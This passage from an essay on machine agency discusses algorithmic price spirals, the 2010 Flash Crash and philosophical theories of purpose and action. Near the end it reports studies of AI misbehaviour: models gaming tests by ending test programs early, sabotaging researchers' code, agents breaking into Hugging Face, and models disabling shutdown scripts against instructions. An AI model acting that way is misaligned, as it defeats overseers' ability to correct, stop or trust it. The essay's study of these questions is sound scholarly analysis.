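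A defender of the framework can reply that economists don't require an agent to feel bound by a promise. Their principal-agent theory is about how to get work done by someone whose interests differ from one's own and whom one can't watch all the time. The purchasing agent meets the second condition, since the manager can't watch it all the time. It is much less clear that it meets the first, because it may not have preferences at all, whereas the knocker-up would have preferred to stay in bed.

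## When automated systems react to one another

A manager who delegates purchasing to software knows what he asked it to do, but the result may also depend on other firms' software. In April 2011, two sellers' pricing programs on Amazon's marketplace raised the price of a biology book to almost $24 million, a figure neither seller had chosen.

The book was Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, a standard work on developmental biology that had gone out of print. Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, recounts that a researcher in his laboratory wanted an extra copy and found 15 used ones, starting at $35.54, and two new ones. A seller called profnath listed one of the new copies at $1,730,045.91. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* gives the price of the other, from a seller called bordeebook, as $2,198,177.95.

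Eisen kept checking the page until he had worked out the rules. Once a day, profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. A few hours later, bordeebook's program set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each cycle therefore multiplied bordeebook's price by

0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684

which is a rise of 26.8 per cent.

| Cycles completed | profnath's price | bordeebook's price |
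|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.73 million | $2.20 million |
| 1 | $2.19 million | $2.79 million |
| 2 | $2.78 million | $3.54 million |
| 5 | $5.68 million | $7.22 million |
| 10 | $18.65 million | $23.70 million |

The last figure matches the price's peak of 23,698,655.93 dollars on 18 April. The same two rules would raise an ordinary price of 135 dollars to that peak in 51 cycles, or about seven weeks.

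Each rule makes some sense by itself. Eisen supposes that profnath had a copy and wanted to sell it for slightly less than anyone else. He guesses that bordeebook had no copy and relied on its better customer ratings to attract buyers. To fill an order, bordeebook would have to buy the book from another seller, so it needed to charge a good deal more than that seller. Neither program had an upper limit on price.

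Both programs also used the same kind of feedback that keeps the wholesaler's stock steady. Each measured how far its price was from its intended ratio and corrected the difference. But profnath's price was meant to be 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and bordeebook's was meant to be 1.270589 times profnath's. Both ratios could hold only if profnath's price were 1.2684 times itself, which is possible only at zero. So each correction created a new error for the other program to correct. If bordeebook had multiplied by 1.001 instead, the product of the two ratios would have been 0.9993, and both prices would have drifted slowly downward.

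On 19 April profnath's price dropped to 106.23 dollars, and bordeebook's soon followed, falling to 134.97 dollars. Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found the price back up at 237.19 dollars on 23 April, so the pricing rules had apparently stayed in place.

### Demetis and Lee on technology as a system

Demetis and Lee use the book as one of their examples in a 2017 conference paper, *When humans using the IT artifact becomes IT using the human artifact*. They argue that information technology has changed from an artifact that people shape and use for their own ends into a system that shapes and uses people for its ends.

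To support this, Demetis and Lee list six requirements for something to count as a system. Three come from the founders of general systems theory, such as the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy, and three from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann. The last column of the table applies the six requirements to the book prices, which Demetis and Lee mention only briefly.

| Requirement | Meaning | The two pricing programs |
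|---|---|---|
| The whole is more than the sum of its parts | The whole has properties that no part has | Neither rule alone produces growth of 26.8 per cent |
| Goal-seeking | The system works toward an end | Each program seeks a ratio, but the pair has no obvious end |
| Transformation | The system turns inputs into outputs | Each program turns the rival's price into its own |
| Self-reference and autopoiesis | The system uses information about itself and, if it is autopoietic, continually reproduces itself | Each price affects its own next value, but the programs don't reproduce themselves |
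| System and environment | A boundary separates the system from everything else | One can draw the boundary around the programs and leave the sellers outside |
| Communication | One part issues information and another part understands it | One program posts a price and the other responds by its rule |

Demetis and Lee base their argument mainly on Luhmann's distinction between system and environment. For Luhmann, a system exists only in relation to an environment, and the environment is more than whatever is left over. Demetis and Lee allow that the environment of technology could contain people, other technology or both. They argue that technology has taken over so many functions that it has "cast out" people into its environment, where they supply inputs and react to results. Someone who searches the web, for instance, chooses among pages that a program has already selected and ranked,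 and almost 90 per cent of people never look past the top ten.

Luhmann also separated communication from human minds. He divided communication into an utterance, the information it contains, and understanding. Demetis and Lee admit that understanding is the hardest part to find in a machine. They replace it with a prewritten rule that accepts or rejects the information and triggers a response. This is enough to describe what happened between profnath and bordeebook, but it makes the definition of "understanding" so broad that it includes what a coin-sorting machine does.

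If communication as Luhmann defines it never included minds, then people were already outside the system when traders shouted prices at one another across a room. Their position outside follows from the definition, so it can't be evidence that computers "cast out" people. Demetis and Lee need a separate argument that people have lost control.

Demetis and Lee respond to the objection that human beings design the algorithms, so whatever the algorithms do is an extension of human decisions. They accept that a designer may control a single program, but argue that this control does not extend to thousands of programs reacting to one another, because what each designer intended soon stops determining the outcome.

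In their example, company A's program will sell a share for anything from 20 down to 10 dollars, and company B's will buy it for anything from 6 up to 12, so they can trade only between 10 and 12 dollars. Neither designer knows the other's limits, so neither knows that most of the range they programmed is useless. But two people haggling over a second-hand bicycle don't know each other's limits either, and nobody concludes that the trade has taken control from them. The book example is a better answer to the sceptic, because both designers knew their own rules perfectly and still got a price that made no sense to either of them.

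### The Flash Crash

Demetis and Lee's main case is the Flash Crash, a collapse of American share prices on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. Cliff and Northrop report in *The Global Financial Markets* that the Dow Jones index of large American companies lost more than 600 points in a few minutes and regained most of the loss in less than twenty minutes. Shares in some well-known companies traded at one cent, and shares in others at 100,000 dollars.

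Two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated for almost five months before publishing *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote its account at length in *The Flash Crash*. Prices were already unusually volatile that day, and there were fewer buyers than normal. At 2.32 pm a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about 4.1 billion dollars, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. Officials confirmed that the seller was Waddell & Reed, according to the Los Angeles Times (2010).

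The company sold through a program set to target 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. At first, other traders absorbed the sales, including high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and seldom hold much for long. By about 2.44 pm the high-frequency traders were selling aggressively too. Their trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster, although the market had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier orders.

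A small model shows how this can get out of hand. Suppose that everyone else trades 10,000 contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells leads to m trades in all, because fast traders pass it on to one another. Then

next minute's volume = 10,000 + m × 0.09 × this minute's volume

If m is 5, the volume settles at about 18,200 contracts a minute. If m is 12, each extra contract of volume produces 1.08 more in the next minute, so the volume keeps growing for as long as the program has contracts left to sell. The dividing line is m = 1/0.09, or about 11. The real market was much more complicated, but the mistake in the rule is easy to see. High volume usually means there are plenty of buyers, but here it could also mean that traders were passing the same contracts back and forth.

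The program sold about 35,000 contracts in thirteen minutes. At 28 seconds past 2.45 pm, offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of what they had been that morning, and a safety program at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. The exchange then worked out a new starting price by auction, as it does every morning. The E-mini stabilised and soon began to recover, but many individual shares continued to fall. By 3.08 pm most prices were back to normal.

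The wholesaler's reordering program would make the reverse mistake, because it reads the stock and ignores the price. If its supplier, who charges 21 euros a box, and a rival supplier used the two booksellers' rules, the price would be about 111 euros a week later. The program would still order the usual 20 boxes a day, for about 2,200 euros instead of 420. The purchasing agent would at least compare offers and be limited by its budget, and the clerk with the spreadsheet would presumably call the supplier.

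### Was there a cause?

Demetis and Lee see the crash as technology reacting to itself. One program's output prompts another program to respond, and that response feeds back into the first, while people watch from outside the system. They stress that no single algorithm contained an error. They also claim that investigators could not identify a specific trigger, and conclude that such events should not be understood in terms of cause and effect.

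But Demetis and Lee acknowledge elsewhere in the same paper that the investigators did name a trigger, which was the fund's decision to sell 75,000 contracts with a program that ignored price. Cliff and Northrop report that many market practitioners preferred a different account by Nanex, a company that analyses market data, but that dispute is about which cause mattered most, not whether there was one. Events in a loop also have causes, since anyone can calculate what would have happened to the book's price if bordeebook had used a different multiplier.

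Cliff and Northrop also note that the official findings mention no bug, and they call the crash a "normal failure". The term builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that accidents are practically inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and depend closely on one another. So a program can run exactly as its designer wrote it and still contribute to a disaster. This weakens the sceptic's reply that whatever algorithms do is a human decision carried out later, but it doesn't support the further idea that the technology had goals of its own.

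Demetis and Lee emphasize the automatic pause because it means that people now need more technology to control the technology they have. They say the pause gives people time to adjust their programs before setting them against each other again. But the pause lasted only five seconds, which is enough time to press a button but hardly enough to rethink a trading strategy, so people may have had even less influence here than Demetis and Lee suggest. On the other hand, people at the exchange had decided beforehand how far the price could move before trading stopped and how long the pause would last, and it worked as they had designed it.

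### The fast traders and Navinder Sarao

If programs caused the crash by reacting to one another in new ways, one might expect the fast traders to have acted differently that afternoon. Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before, including the accounts on both sides. They grouped the accounts by how they had traded on the earlier days, then compared second-by-second changes in each group's holdings with changes in the price.

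High-frequency traders tended to buy in the same seconds as the price rose, and this pattern did not change when prices collapsed. It did change for slower intermediaries, which Kirilenko and colleagues call market makers. Together, the two groups never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts, a small fraction of what the fund wanted to sell. This fits an older kind of explanation, in which a market crashes because a seller wants to sell more than the middlemen, whether people or computers, can hold.

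A program that keeps behaving the same way can still do harm when conditions change, as the fund's program did. Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues concluded in a 2011 draft that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that these traders had contributed by demanding to trade immediately, ahead of others. The research is therefore consistent with Demetis and Lee's feedback loop, but it counts against the idea that the programs had become something that behaved in a new way.

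American prosecutors put part of the blame for the 2010 flash crash on one trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, who worked from his parents' home in London. Police arrested him in April 2015. According to DW's *'Flash crash' trader pleads guilty in US* (2016), prosecutors said he had used a modified program to place large sell orders, which pushed prices down, and then cancelled them and bought at the lower price. Traders call this spoofing. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, as his lawyers at Dechert (2020) confirm. He had spent four months in a London jail, and a judge in Chicago added a year of home detention. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) attributes the light sentence to his "extraordinary cooperation" in identifying other cheats.

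Sarao's conviction is poor evidence about what caused the 2010 flash crash, because his offence was placing orders he didn't mean to carry out, which was illegal whether or not the market crashed. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined the market in much finer detail than the regulators had. They blamed market conditions combined with a large, badly executed sell order, and thought it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders could have caused the crash, according to FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*.

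The case weakens the view that people merely supply inputs. If the prosecutors were right about his method, Sarao understood how other traders, many of them programs, would respond to a large order, and he used their responses to make money. His own program was an ordinary tool, and other people's programs briefly served as his tools too.

### Where the people are

The social critic Ivan Illich also thought that the age of tools had ended, but for a different reason. According to a summary by the blog Joining the Digital Dots (2011), he distinguished tools, which are separate from their users, from systems, which make users part of themselves.

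The purchasing clerk can stop using her spreadsheet, but the bookbinder who wants credit cannot opt out of the programs that assess her, although she never used any of them. Suppose that the wholesaler reports its refusals to a credit agency, whose program treats each refusal as a sign of risk and raises her estimated risk from 8 to 11 per cent. A second wholesaler, with a threshold of 10.7 per cent, now refuses her too, and its report raises the estimate again, so each refusal can lead to more.

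Demetis and Lee agree with Illich that "tool" is the wrong word, but they think the system has expelled people, while he thinks it has absorbed them. Both descriptions fit the booksellers. They were outside the system in that they took no part in the daily price changes. But they were also part of it, because the programs were trading in their names, one seller supposedly had the book, and either seller could stop the cycle by typing in a new price.

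Evidence may not be able to settle which of these is right. In *Back to the Future*, the systems theorist Mingers (2017) criticises the earlier paper in which Demetis and Lee set out the six requirements. He argues that in the social world, unlike the world of physical systems, an observer constructs the boundary between a system and its environment. An engineer who wants to know why the price exploded can draw the boundary around two programs, while a consumer lawyer would include the sellers. If Mingers is right, the statement that technology has cast people out reflects where someone drew the boundary.

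Mingers also criticizes the other requirements. He considers "more than the sum of its parts" too vague to be useful, since a program that doesn't run is only the sum of its lines, and a team that constantly argues may be less than the sum of its members. Many systems don't seek goals or settle into equilibrium. Luhmann's theory of communication is one of several, and Mingers doubts that it is the most fruitful.

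Two of the six requirements also seem to conflict. One requires the system to be autopoietic, meaning that it produces itself, as a living cell does, and another requires it to turn inputs into outputs. Mingers points out that an autopoietic system is closed in its organisation and transforms only itself into itself, so it doesn't turn inputs into outputs. The biologist Humberto Maturana, who developed the idea of autopoiesis with Francisco Varela, didn't accept its use outside biology, although Luhmann applied it to society.

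The markets in Demetis and Lee's article are a doubtful case of autopoiesis. A trader had 825 miles of fibre-optic cable laid between Chicago and New York to save three milliseconds. Demetis and Lee treat this as a sign of what the system demands, but people, not the programs, paid for the cable and laid it. A cell also depends on outside supplies, but it builds its own membrane from them, whereas people write the trading programs.

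Much of Mingers's advice would suit a study of the Flash Crash, although he was writing about the general theory rather than the crash. He recommends looking at feedback, new properties that appear when parts combine, and the mechanisms that could have produced the events. A study could do all of this without claiming that technology uses people.

### An agent or a traffic jam

On a busy motorway, one driver brakes a little and each driver behind brakes a little harder, until cars half a mile back come to a stop. The jam, which nobody intended, can then move slowly backwards while the cars in it move forwards, and it can last long after the first driver has left the motorway.

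A traffic jam meets several of the six requirements. One can distinguish it from the rest of the road, it has a speed and direction that none of the cars has, it turns moving cars into stationary ones, and brake lights pass information from each driver to the next. Yet no one thinks that the jam uses motorists for its own ends. Demetis and Lee could fairly reply that their list defines systems, not agents. But then a system needs something more to have ends, and loss of human control isn't enough, since people don't control landslides and landslides have no ends.

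Cliff and Northrop mention London's Millennium Bridge, which opened in June 2000 and closed two days later because it swayed when groups of people walked across it. The bridge was stable by itself, but the bridge and its users together produced the swaying, which took two years to fix. Engineers needed to study that combination, but they didn't need to suppose that it was trying to do anything.

The test that the broken clock failed, whether a thing recovers from a disturbance, also applies here. Profnath's program passes on its own, because if someone had changed only profnath's price, the program would have put it back to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Together, the two programs fail, because there was no price at which they would have stopped. The price did begin to climb again after it fell to about 100 dollars, but it was not returning to any particular level, since it would have climbed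 at the same 26.8 per cent a cycle from 50 dollars or from 5,000.

The stock market is harder to classify, because prices did return to roughly where they had been. The recovery on 6 May looked more like the pursuit of a goal than the crash did. It probably happened because many traders, using their own judgement or their programs' estimates, bought what looked cheap. Each trader had a purpose, and together they corrected the price, though none of them was aiming for the level it reached. This could be called goal-seeking in the same thin sense that applies to the reordering program, but the goal-seeking system would then include people.

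Programs can also work together on a shared problem, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did, unlike drivers in a traffic jam, who are each trying to reach their own destination. Such a group can more plausibly be described as a single agent than the market can, although OpenAI had given each member the goal separately.

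## Whose goals the system pursues

OpenAI set the passing score that its agents pursued, and the wholesaler's manager typed in the stock level that the reordering program works towards. A hammer's purpose comes from people in the same way. A purpose is derived if a thing has it only because someone made or uses the thing for that purpose. If all of a system's goals are derived, the system looks like a tool, however many steps it works out by itself.

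Some information-systems researchers conclude that a system has no goals of its own by tracing its behaviour back to the people who built it. Philosophers who compare machines with living things reach the same conclusion by arguing that nothing is at stake for a machine. A reply that refutes one of these arguments may not refute the other.

### Two theories of who can act

Information-systems researchers took their ideas about agency largely from two sociological theories. Anthony Giddens's structuration theory is about how people and social rules sustain each other. For example, the rule that a manager must approve overtime exists only as long as clerks and managers renew it by asking for approval and giving it. Giddens counts a person as an agent if she can make a difference, whether or not she intends the result. Machines make a difference too, but he locates social rules in people's memories,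 and a machine can't renew a rule by understanding and acting on it. In this theory, only people have agency, and technology is a resource they use.

Actor-network theory, associated with Bruno Latour, describes people and things in the same terms. Anything that plays a part in a network of associations can be an actor. In the refusal of credit to the bookbinder, the actors would include the manager, the scoring program, the payment records and the bookbinder herself. People treat a thing as a "black box" when they rely on it without looking inside.

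In *Socio-Theoretic Accounts of IS*, Rose, Jones and Truex (2005) find neither structuration theory nor actor-network theory convincing on how people and machines interact. Their example is enterprise resource planning systems, large software packages that handle a company's orders, accounts and staff records. People build and install these packages, yet the packages seem to change whole organisations. Structuration theory cannot easily explain how something without agency can do that, while many readers of actor-network theory cannot accept that a software package has the same powers as an accountant.

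In 1999, Jones proposed a compromise between Giddens's and Latour's theories, under which things have agency but no intentions. Rose and Truex object in *Machine Agency as Perceived Autonomy* that this fits neither theory. Giddens holds that things have no agency, while Latour describes them as recruiting allies and delegating tasks, which seems to require intentions.

### Autonomy in the eye of the user

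Rose and Truex look at how an analyst comes to see a machine as acting. The analyst can examine the machine at a single moment or follow its history, and can study its users or its developers. The machine seems to act when the analyst watches it briefly in use, but an analyst who follows its development over time finds that the developers made the choices.

The main example is a cash machine. On the first day it pays out, and the customer buys lunch for his friends. On the second it is out of order, and on the third it works but refuses to give him money. It refuses because a programmer wrote a rule, supplied by the bank, against paying overdrawn customers. To someone who doesn't know this, the refusal looks like the machine's decision. In another case, users of an office application found it too slow. The speed resulted from many decisions about features, hardware and the network, all of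 which people could in principle reverse, although it seemed to be a property of the software.

Rose and Truex conclude that machine agency is "perceived autonomy", the appearance of independence from the people who developed the machine. They take the appearance seriously because it affects how users behave, and they advise analysts to keep both views in mind. This advice is sensible because the bookbinder has nobody to argue with unless she looks past the program that refused her to the manager who raised his estimate of what a default costs.

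However, if a history of other people's decisions were enough to rule out agency in a machine, it would also rule out agency in people. Rose and Truex replace the cash machine with a human teller, who also refuses to pay because the bank taught him the same rule. His refusal can be traced back through his training to his teachers and parents. Rose and Truex say that he differs from the machine because he can vary his response, for instance by renegotiating the overdraft, and can override the rule as a last resort. But this is a difference in what the teller and the machine can do now, and it exists whether or not anyone looks into their pasts, so autonomy in this sense is more than a perception.

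They then imagine a cash machine that holds a conversation, judges whether a customer is creditworthy and calls its manager about cases it can't handle. They write that if it could do everything the teller does, one would have to attribute agency to it. The wholesaler's purchasing agent has some of these abilities, since it negotiates with suppliers and asked its manager about the extra 4,200 euros.

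Tracing the history also works less well for a trained system. Someone wrote the cash machine's rule, whereas the purchasing agent's decision to split an order between two suppliers came from a model's training. Developers chose the training tasks and how to score them, but none of them decided to split the order.

Rose and Jones later developed Jones's compromise into what they called the double dance of agency. In their account, people and machines have different kinds of agency, and what happens in an organisation results from their interaction. When the purchasing agent requests permission to exceed its budget, for example, the manager may change the limit, which changes the agent's next plan. This describes the wholesaler's office better than an account in which only the manager acts. It doesn't answer the objection, though, because the machine could interact with people in this way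 and still have only derived purposes.

### Serving a purpose and having one

In 1953 the philosopher Hans Jonas criticised the cyberneticians for confusing serving a purpose with having one. He argued that a target-seeking torpedo only serves a purpose, since the hit matters to the navy that fired it and not to the torpedo. The outcome of a hunt does matter to the animal that hunts, because the animal needs food to continually replace the material of its body, and it cannot exist without doing so.

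The reordering program has no such need. If someone switches it off for a month, the warehouse runs out of paper, but the program is unharmed and will resume where it left off when it is switched back on.

Jonas's argument, unlike Rose and Truex's, does not depend on who made the machine. A torpedo that came together by chance in a scrapyard would have no maker to give it a purpose, and by his reasoning it would have no purpose of its own either. A living cell that a chemist assembled to order would have a purpose of its own, even though the chemist also had plans for it.

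Nahas traces the distinction to Aristotle and Kant. A knife has an extrinsic purpose, which comes from its maker or user, whereas an organism seems directed towards its own growth and survival by its own activity. Kant thought this was possible because the parts of an organism produce and maintain one another. Nahas adds that a knife is for cutting only because there are agents who want to cut things. On this view, the cyberneticians were wrong to explain the purposes of organisms by comparing them with artifacts, because the purposes of artifacts depend on those of organisms.

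The meaning of "at stake" is less clear. If it means that the animal feels hunger or fear, the argument is about consciousness and has little bearing on bacteria. If it means only that a thing must stay active to exist, then a candle flame also has something at stake. Some organisms don't even meet that condition, since bacterial spores survive for years with almost no activity and then revive, rather like a program that someone switches back on.

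### Three conditions for an agent

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde turned the idea into three conditions that one can check against particular cases. An agent must be an individual, be the source of its activity, and act according to its own norms.

Individuality means that a system separates itself from its surroundings, rather than being separated by an observer. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. If every individual needed an observer to pick it out, the observer would need another observer, and so on without end. A cell stops this regress because it produces the membrane that encloses it.

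The second condition, which they call interactional asymmetry, is harder to define. An obvious approach is to ask which side supplies the energy, as Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow did when they classed a soaring bird as passive. But a gliding bird steers to where it wants to go with tiny movements of its wings, and that looks like an action. One could also measure statistically how much each side influences the other. Yet a person who dives from a cliff and a person who falls off it move in almost the same way for most of the descent. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore look for changes in the conditions of the interaction. In simplified form, their model is

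change in the system = F(system, environment, conditions)

change in the environment = G(system, environment, conditions)

change in some of the conditions = H(system)

Unlike the first two equations, the third treats the system differently from the environment. When the diver jumps, she moves herself from a situation where the ground holds her up to one where she falls. The third equation applies only at certain times, because she can't undo the jump once she is falling.

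The final condition is normativity, which requires that an action be aimed at something. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from the person's own body, but they have no aim, so they are not actions. The norm must also come from the system itself. A bacterium that fails to reach food will die, so it can fail by a standard that its own organisation sets, whereas a planet can't fail to follow its orbit.

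The table gives four of their cases and then applies the conditions to two of the wholesaler's systems.

| Case | Individual? | Source of the activity? | Norms of its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes |
| A person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| A kitten that its mother warms | Yes | No | Yes |
| A bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes |
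| The reordering program | No | Doubtful | No |
| The purchasing agent | No | Yes | No |

The purchasing agent meets the second test fairly well, because it changes the terms on which paper arrives when it switches suppliers. The reordering program only responds to shortages within terms that others set. But Barandiaran and colleagues admit that a modeller can often choose whether to treat something as a condition of the interaction or as part of it, so this difference shouldn't count for much. Both systems clearly fail the other two tests. People decided which files and programs make up the purchasing agent, and running out of paper doesn't affect any of them.

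Barandiaran and colleagues count a living thing as an agent if it regulates its dealings with its surroundings, but they don't require agents to be alive. Their full definition requires a network of processes that depend on one another and would die out without each other, and that adjusts its dealings with the environment in ways that help to keep the network going. Habits or patterns of brain activity might form such a network, and in principle software could too. The definition excludes a system that only optimises a function someone has fixed from outside, which rules out the reordering program and seems to rule out any model that merely maximises its training score.

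Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, still bases agency on systems that maintain themselves and contrasts the goals of agents with mere equilibria. The wholesaler's stock settles at 460 boxes, which would be such an equilibrium.

The firm could try to give its purchasing agent a stake by opening an account from which the agent pays for its own computing time, and letting it stop running if the money runs out. The agent would then be more like the bacterium, because bad purchases would threaten its activity. But its weights would still be stored on a disk, and anyone could restart it. The link between purchases and survival would also exist only because the firm had set it up, and the firm could remove it.

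More generally, self-maintenance may not be the right source of norms. A salmon swims upriver, spawns and dies. Spawning does nothing to keep the salmon alive, but it plainly isn't a failure by the salmon's standards. Nahas compares self-maintenance theories with a newer "ecological" theory. He thinks self-maintenance theories explain how purposes can exist physically but allow organisms too narrow a range of them. He proposes that agents pursue a way of life, which for a salmon would include the last journey. That seems to describe animals better, but it makes the boundary with machines less definite, because someone would have to show why a purchasing agent's daily routine of emails and orders isn't a way of life.

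### Are human purposes derived too?

Richard Dawkins described organisms as survival machines for their genes. Daniel Dennett used this idea to argue that human purposes are as derived as a machine's. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalls being surprised that philosophers dismissed the suggestion as too radical even though the biology behind it was uncontroversial.

Dennett imagines a person who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to carry her sleeping body for the 400 years until then. Because she can't give it orders while she sleeps, the robot must find energy, avoid danger, make plans and form alliances with other robots. Some of its projects may last a century, and another robot might even persuade it to abandon her. Those who hold that an artifact can have only derived purposes must say that all of the robot's purposes are derived, because it exists only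 to protect her. Dennett replies that natural selection built human bodies to carry genes, so human purposes must be derived as well.

A system's purpose may still be its own even if it came from somewhere else, just as a woman's love for her children is hers even if it came from natural selection. Tracing a machine's purpose back to its developers therefore does not settle whose purpose it is.

Dennett also used the example of a frog that snaps at a lead pellet. The frog made a mistake if it was after a fly, but not if it was after any small dark thing that moves. Its behaviour fits both descriptions, just as the reordering program's behaviour did not show whether it aimed at 500 boxes or 460. One can ask the manager about the program, but for the frog one can ask only what the response was useful for in its ancestors. Dennett thinks that if this leaves several good answers, there is no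 further fact to find, and that the same is true of people.

*The Biological plausibility of Dennett's Account* argues that the comparison with natural selection misrepresents how selection works. The philosopher Elliott Sober gave one reason for caution. If a class admits only children who can read, the admission rule explains why everyone in the room can read, but not why any particular child can. Similarly, selection may explain why a trait is common without explaining why any particular animal has it. Biologists and philosophers disagree about how widely this point applies, since over many generations selection also influences which new variants can arise.

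A simpler difference is that the robot's builder had a purpose, while natural selection, as Dennett stresses, has none. A frog therefore can't have gotten its purpose from selection, and Jonas could agree that selection produced animals and still hold that purposes began with them. Dennett's story also doesn't show that anything is at stake for the robot, which protects a passenger rather than itself.

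If purposes can come from a process that has none, it matters whether other processes, such as training, might also produce them. The procedure that adjusts a model's weights has no purposes, although its developers do.

### Goals that nobody intended

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a system to play a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the system earned a reward only for reaching the coin. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the system still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

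The system used the same skills as before, but to reach a place that earned it nothing. Throughout training, the goals of getting the coin and getting to the end had produced the same behaviour, so the reward could not favour one over the other. When the researchers placed the coin at random in even a small share of the training levels, the failure became much rarer.

The wholesaler's agent could go wrong in the same way. If the cheapest supplier came first in the list in every training task, a model that learned to order from the first supplier would get a perfect score. If the firm's own list is alphabetical and starts with a supplier who charges 21 euros a box instead of 18, an order of 300 boxes will cost 900 euros too much.

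Nobody built or used the game-playing system to run to the end of the level, so that goal is not a derived purpose in the usual sense. A sceptic can reply that the system has no goal and has only learned to move right, but a similar experiment makes this harder to maintain. Langosco and colleagues trained a system to find cheese that was always in or near the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the system often went to the corner anyway. Getting to a corner of a maze means taking turns that lead away from it, which a system that had only learned to move in one direction would not do.

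Mini, Grietzer and colleagues examined such a network in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). They found that it pursued several goals depending on the situation, and they identified eleven of its internal channels that tracked the cheese. They could partly redirect the network to another place by changing the values in these channels. This kind of evidence, which the 1943 definition of purpose did not require, supports the view that the network has something like a stored target, though a less tidy one than the number 500 in the reordering program.

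Language models provide more recent evidence. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. One trick was to end the test program early so that it reported success. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to do things the training had not rewarded, such as reasoning about harmful goals and trying to sabotage the researchers' code. When the instructions during training presented cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated, but these other behaviours largely disappeared.

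So the training score alone did not determine what the model learned, and the model learned more than the researchers had rewarded. But they had deliberately given it the information about cheating, and they could change the result by rewording an instruction. The experiment is good evidence that developers don't choose all of a model's tendencies, but it gives little reason to think they can't influence the ones they didn't choose.

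In the Hugging Face attack, the goal came from OpenAI, and only the steps were clearly unintended. An agent can take unintended steps while pursuing a purpose derived entirely from others, just as an employee may use dishonest means to do what the boss asked. However, since earlier training had reinforced similar cheating, some of the agents' tendencies may have been unintended too.

These cases refute the claim that a system can only carry out purposes that people gave it. They do not answer Jonas's objection, because the game-playing system lost nothing by missing the coin. A system that protects itself would seem to come closer to answering it. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, 2025) gave models a series of easy mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down. Several models sometimes disabled the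 shutdown program to continue working, even when instructed not to interfere with it. Under some instructions one model did this in as many as 97 per cent of trials, but the rates varied widely between models and with the wording of the instructions.

The design of the experiment suggests that the models stayed on to finish their arithmetic problems rather than out of a will to live. Shutting down would have left the problems unfinished, and training rewards models for finishing. A bacterium, by contrast, finds food in order to stay alive.

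## What philosophers require of an agent

Jonas, like Barandiaran and colleagues, holds that something must matter to an agent, as food matters to a bacterium. Most philosophers who write about action don't require this. They look at what causes a system's behaviour, how well an observer can predict it, or what the system has learned.

Many philosophers now apply these ideas to software. In *(No) Separation of Concerns*, Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026) searched an index of philosophical writing on 1 October 2026 and found 140 papers on AI agents published since 2023. They warn that software engineers use "agent" as a technical term for programs that carry out tasks on their own, whereas philosophers usually have intentional action in mind.

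### Acting for reasons

In 1963 the American philosopher Donald Davidson set out what is now the standard theory of action. In this theory, a person acts when a desire and a belief cause what she does and give her a reason to do it. For example, the purchasing clerk orders 300 boxes because she wants the warehouse to stay full and believes a strike is coming. Liljeholm (2021) describes this theory as the common explanation of agency in philosophy.

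Davidson included causes because a person can have a reason for an action but do it for a different reason. Suppose the clerk dislikes her usual supplier and would enjoy giving an order to his rival. She orders from the rival, but only to save money, because his paper is cheaper. Either desire would justify the order, but only the desire to save money explains it, and Davidson thought this must be because only that desire caused it.

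Donald Davidson later saw that a desire and belief can cause what a person does without making it intentional. In his example, a climber is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and believes that loosening his grip would do it, and this thought unnerves him so much that his hands slip. His desire and belief caused the fall and would give a reason for it, yet he didn't drop the man intentionally. Philosophers still disagree about how to exclude such cases from intentional action.

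With software, a more pressing difficulty is what counts as a belief or a desire. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines beliefs as representations of what things are like, and desires as representations of a state to be achieved or as rankings of such states. It concludes that there are good reasons to attribute both to many AI systems. By these definitions, even the reordering program arguably has both, because its record of 300 boxes represents the stock, its target of 500 represents a state to be achieved, and together they cause the order.

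Stricter definitions exclude the program. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung adopts conditions from the philosophers Newen and Starzak, under which a belief must be able to combine with other beliefs and different desires, and must respond to new evidence. The program can use the figure of 300 in only one calculation. If the record sticks at 300 while boxes pile up, no other information available to the program can make it revise the figure, whereas the clerk could see the error by looking at the shelves.

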